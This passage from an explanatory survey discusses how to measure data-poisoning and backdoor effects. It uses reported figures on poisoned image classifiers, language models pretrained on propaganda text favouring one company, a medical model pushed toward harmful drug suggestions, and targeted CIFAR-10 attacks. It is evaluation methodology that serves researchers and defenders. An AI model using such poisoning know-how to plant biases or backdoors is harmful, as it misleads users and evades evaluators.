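| Network | Clean model, ordinary → noisy | Relative drop | Poisoned model, ordinary → noisy | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 89% → 80% | 10.1% | 75% → 45% | 40.0% |
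| ResNet18 | 81% → 60% | 25.9% | 76% → 41% | 46.1% |
| ResNet50 | 78% → 63% | 19.2% | 73% → 37% | 49.3% |

A clean ResNet18 lost 21 points of accuracy when noise was added, so a large drop alone doesn't prove poisoning. Accuracy on noisy images depends on both a model's accuracy without noise and how much the noise lowers it. The poisoned VGG16 scored 35 points below the clean one on noisy images, but it was already 14 points behind without noise. For ResNet50, the gap was 26 points with noise and 5 without.

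Poisoning can make a model easier to fool with deliberately altered images without changing its ordinary accuracy. For ResNet18 on TinyImageNet, He and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would make the network misclassify each image. With one search method, the average size of that change fell from 0.28% of the image's magnitude to 0.09% after poisoning, while accuracy stayed at 72%.

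The same test is less useful for detecting backdoors. On VGG16, the corresponding figure was 1.19% for the clean model, 0.32% after deferred poisoning, and between 0.64% and 1.01% after five ordinary backdoor attacks. He et al. conclude that backdoors don't make a model more vulnerable to disturbances, although all five backdoor figures are below the clean model's. An evaluator looking for a backdoor would still need to test for the trigger.

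### Points or shares for targeted effects

Researchers who measure the targeted behaviour directly must again choose between absolute and relative figures. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) pretrained language models on data containing small amounts of text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often each model preferred statements favouring that company to the same statements with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50%.

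They report the shift, in points, from a clean model of the same size, before and after fine-tuning on clean data. Dividing the second shift by the first gives the share of the effect that survived fine-tuning.

| Model size | Poison, share of training text | Shift before fine-tuning (points) | Shift after fine-tuning (points) | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | 0.1% | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
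| 1.3 billion parameters | 0.1% | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |
| 65 million parameters | 0.001% | 3.0 | 1.8 | 60% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 0.001% | 11.2 | 2.3 | 21% |

At the higher poisoning rate, the larger model did better on both measures after fine-tuning. At the lower rate, the two measures rank the models in opposite orders. The larger model kept a smaller share of its initial shift but more points, because that shift was nearly four times as large as the smaller model's. The same kind of reversal occurs between D and R.

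The remaining points show how far the fine-tuned model's preferences still differ from those of a clean model, so they are the better measure for someone who will use the model. The surviving share is more useful to a researcher studying whether fine-tuning removes poison. Neither measure reliably ranks these two models at the lower rate, because the difference is only half a point and Graf and colleagues tested just 20 held-out comparisons for each of three pairs of companies.

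Ranking the models by level of preference gives yet another order. After fine-tuning at the lower rate, the smaller model preferred the favoured company 58.2% of the time and the larger one 53.6%. But clean models of the same sizes did so 56.5% and 51.3% of the time, so most of the difference between the poisoned models was not caused by the poison.

Ratios become especially unstable when the clean model almost never shows the targeted behaviour. In the medical study by Yang and colleagues, harmful drug suggestions rose from 0.50% to 60.20%, an increase of 59.7 points or a factor of 120. The 95% confidence interval for the clean rate ran from 0% to 3%. If the true clean rate were 3%, the factor would be 20 and the increase 57 points.

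### Averages over targets

An average attack success rate (ASR) can hide large differences between targets, much as average accuracy hides a backdoor. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) poisoned 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set to make a network misclassify one chosen image. They targeted 100 images of planes and tried to get each one classified as each of the nine other classes. They ran each of these 900 attacks eight times with different random starting points.

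The average success rate was 78.94%, but the attack worked all eight times in 58.67% of cases and less than 40% of the time in 17.44%. Xu and colleagues argue that published averages over random targets therefore overstate how well attacks work against the hardest targets, and that evaluators should report results for those targets separately.

To predict which images are hard to attack, they trained 100 clean networks and recorded how often each image was classified correctly over the course of training. The average attack success rate was 47.28% for the 50 planes that the networks classified most consistently and 93.83% for the 50 they classified least consistently. Some of the second figure may not be due to poison. In a later analysis of all ten classes, Xu and colleagues removed 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of image and wrong class because the clean model already assigned the image to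 that class.

Which targets to report depends on who chooses them. A researcher who claims that an attack works on any image should test it on the most resistant ones. If an attacker can pick among many images, the defender should worry about the easiest targets, and the 78.94% average understates the danger. If the attacker needs one particular malware file to pass as safe, the relevant figure is the success rate for that file, which may be far from either average.

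The method for finding hard targets is also imperfect. Among 200 randomly chosen planes, the correlation between consistent classification and attack success was only −0.144 for the main attack, but −0.511 for another. On TinyImageNet, the pattern partly reversed. When the main attack was used to move images into one particular class, it succeeded 65.6% of the time on the most consistently classified images but only 25.0% on the least consistent. Xu and colleagues attribute this to undertrained networks, since the dataset has only 500 training images per class. To find the success rate for a particular target on such a dataset, an evaluator would have to run the attack on that target.
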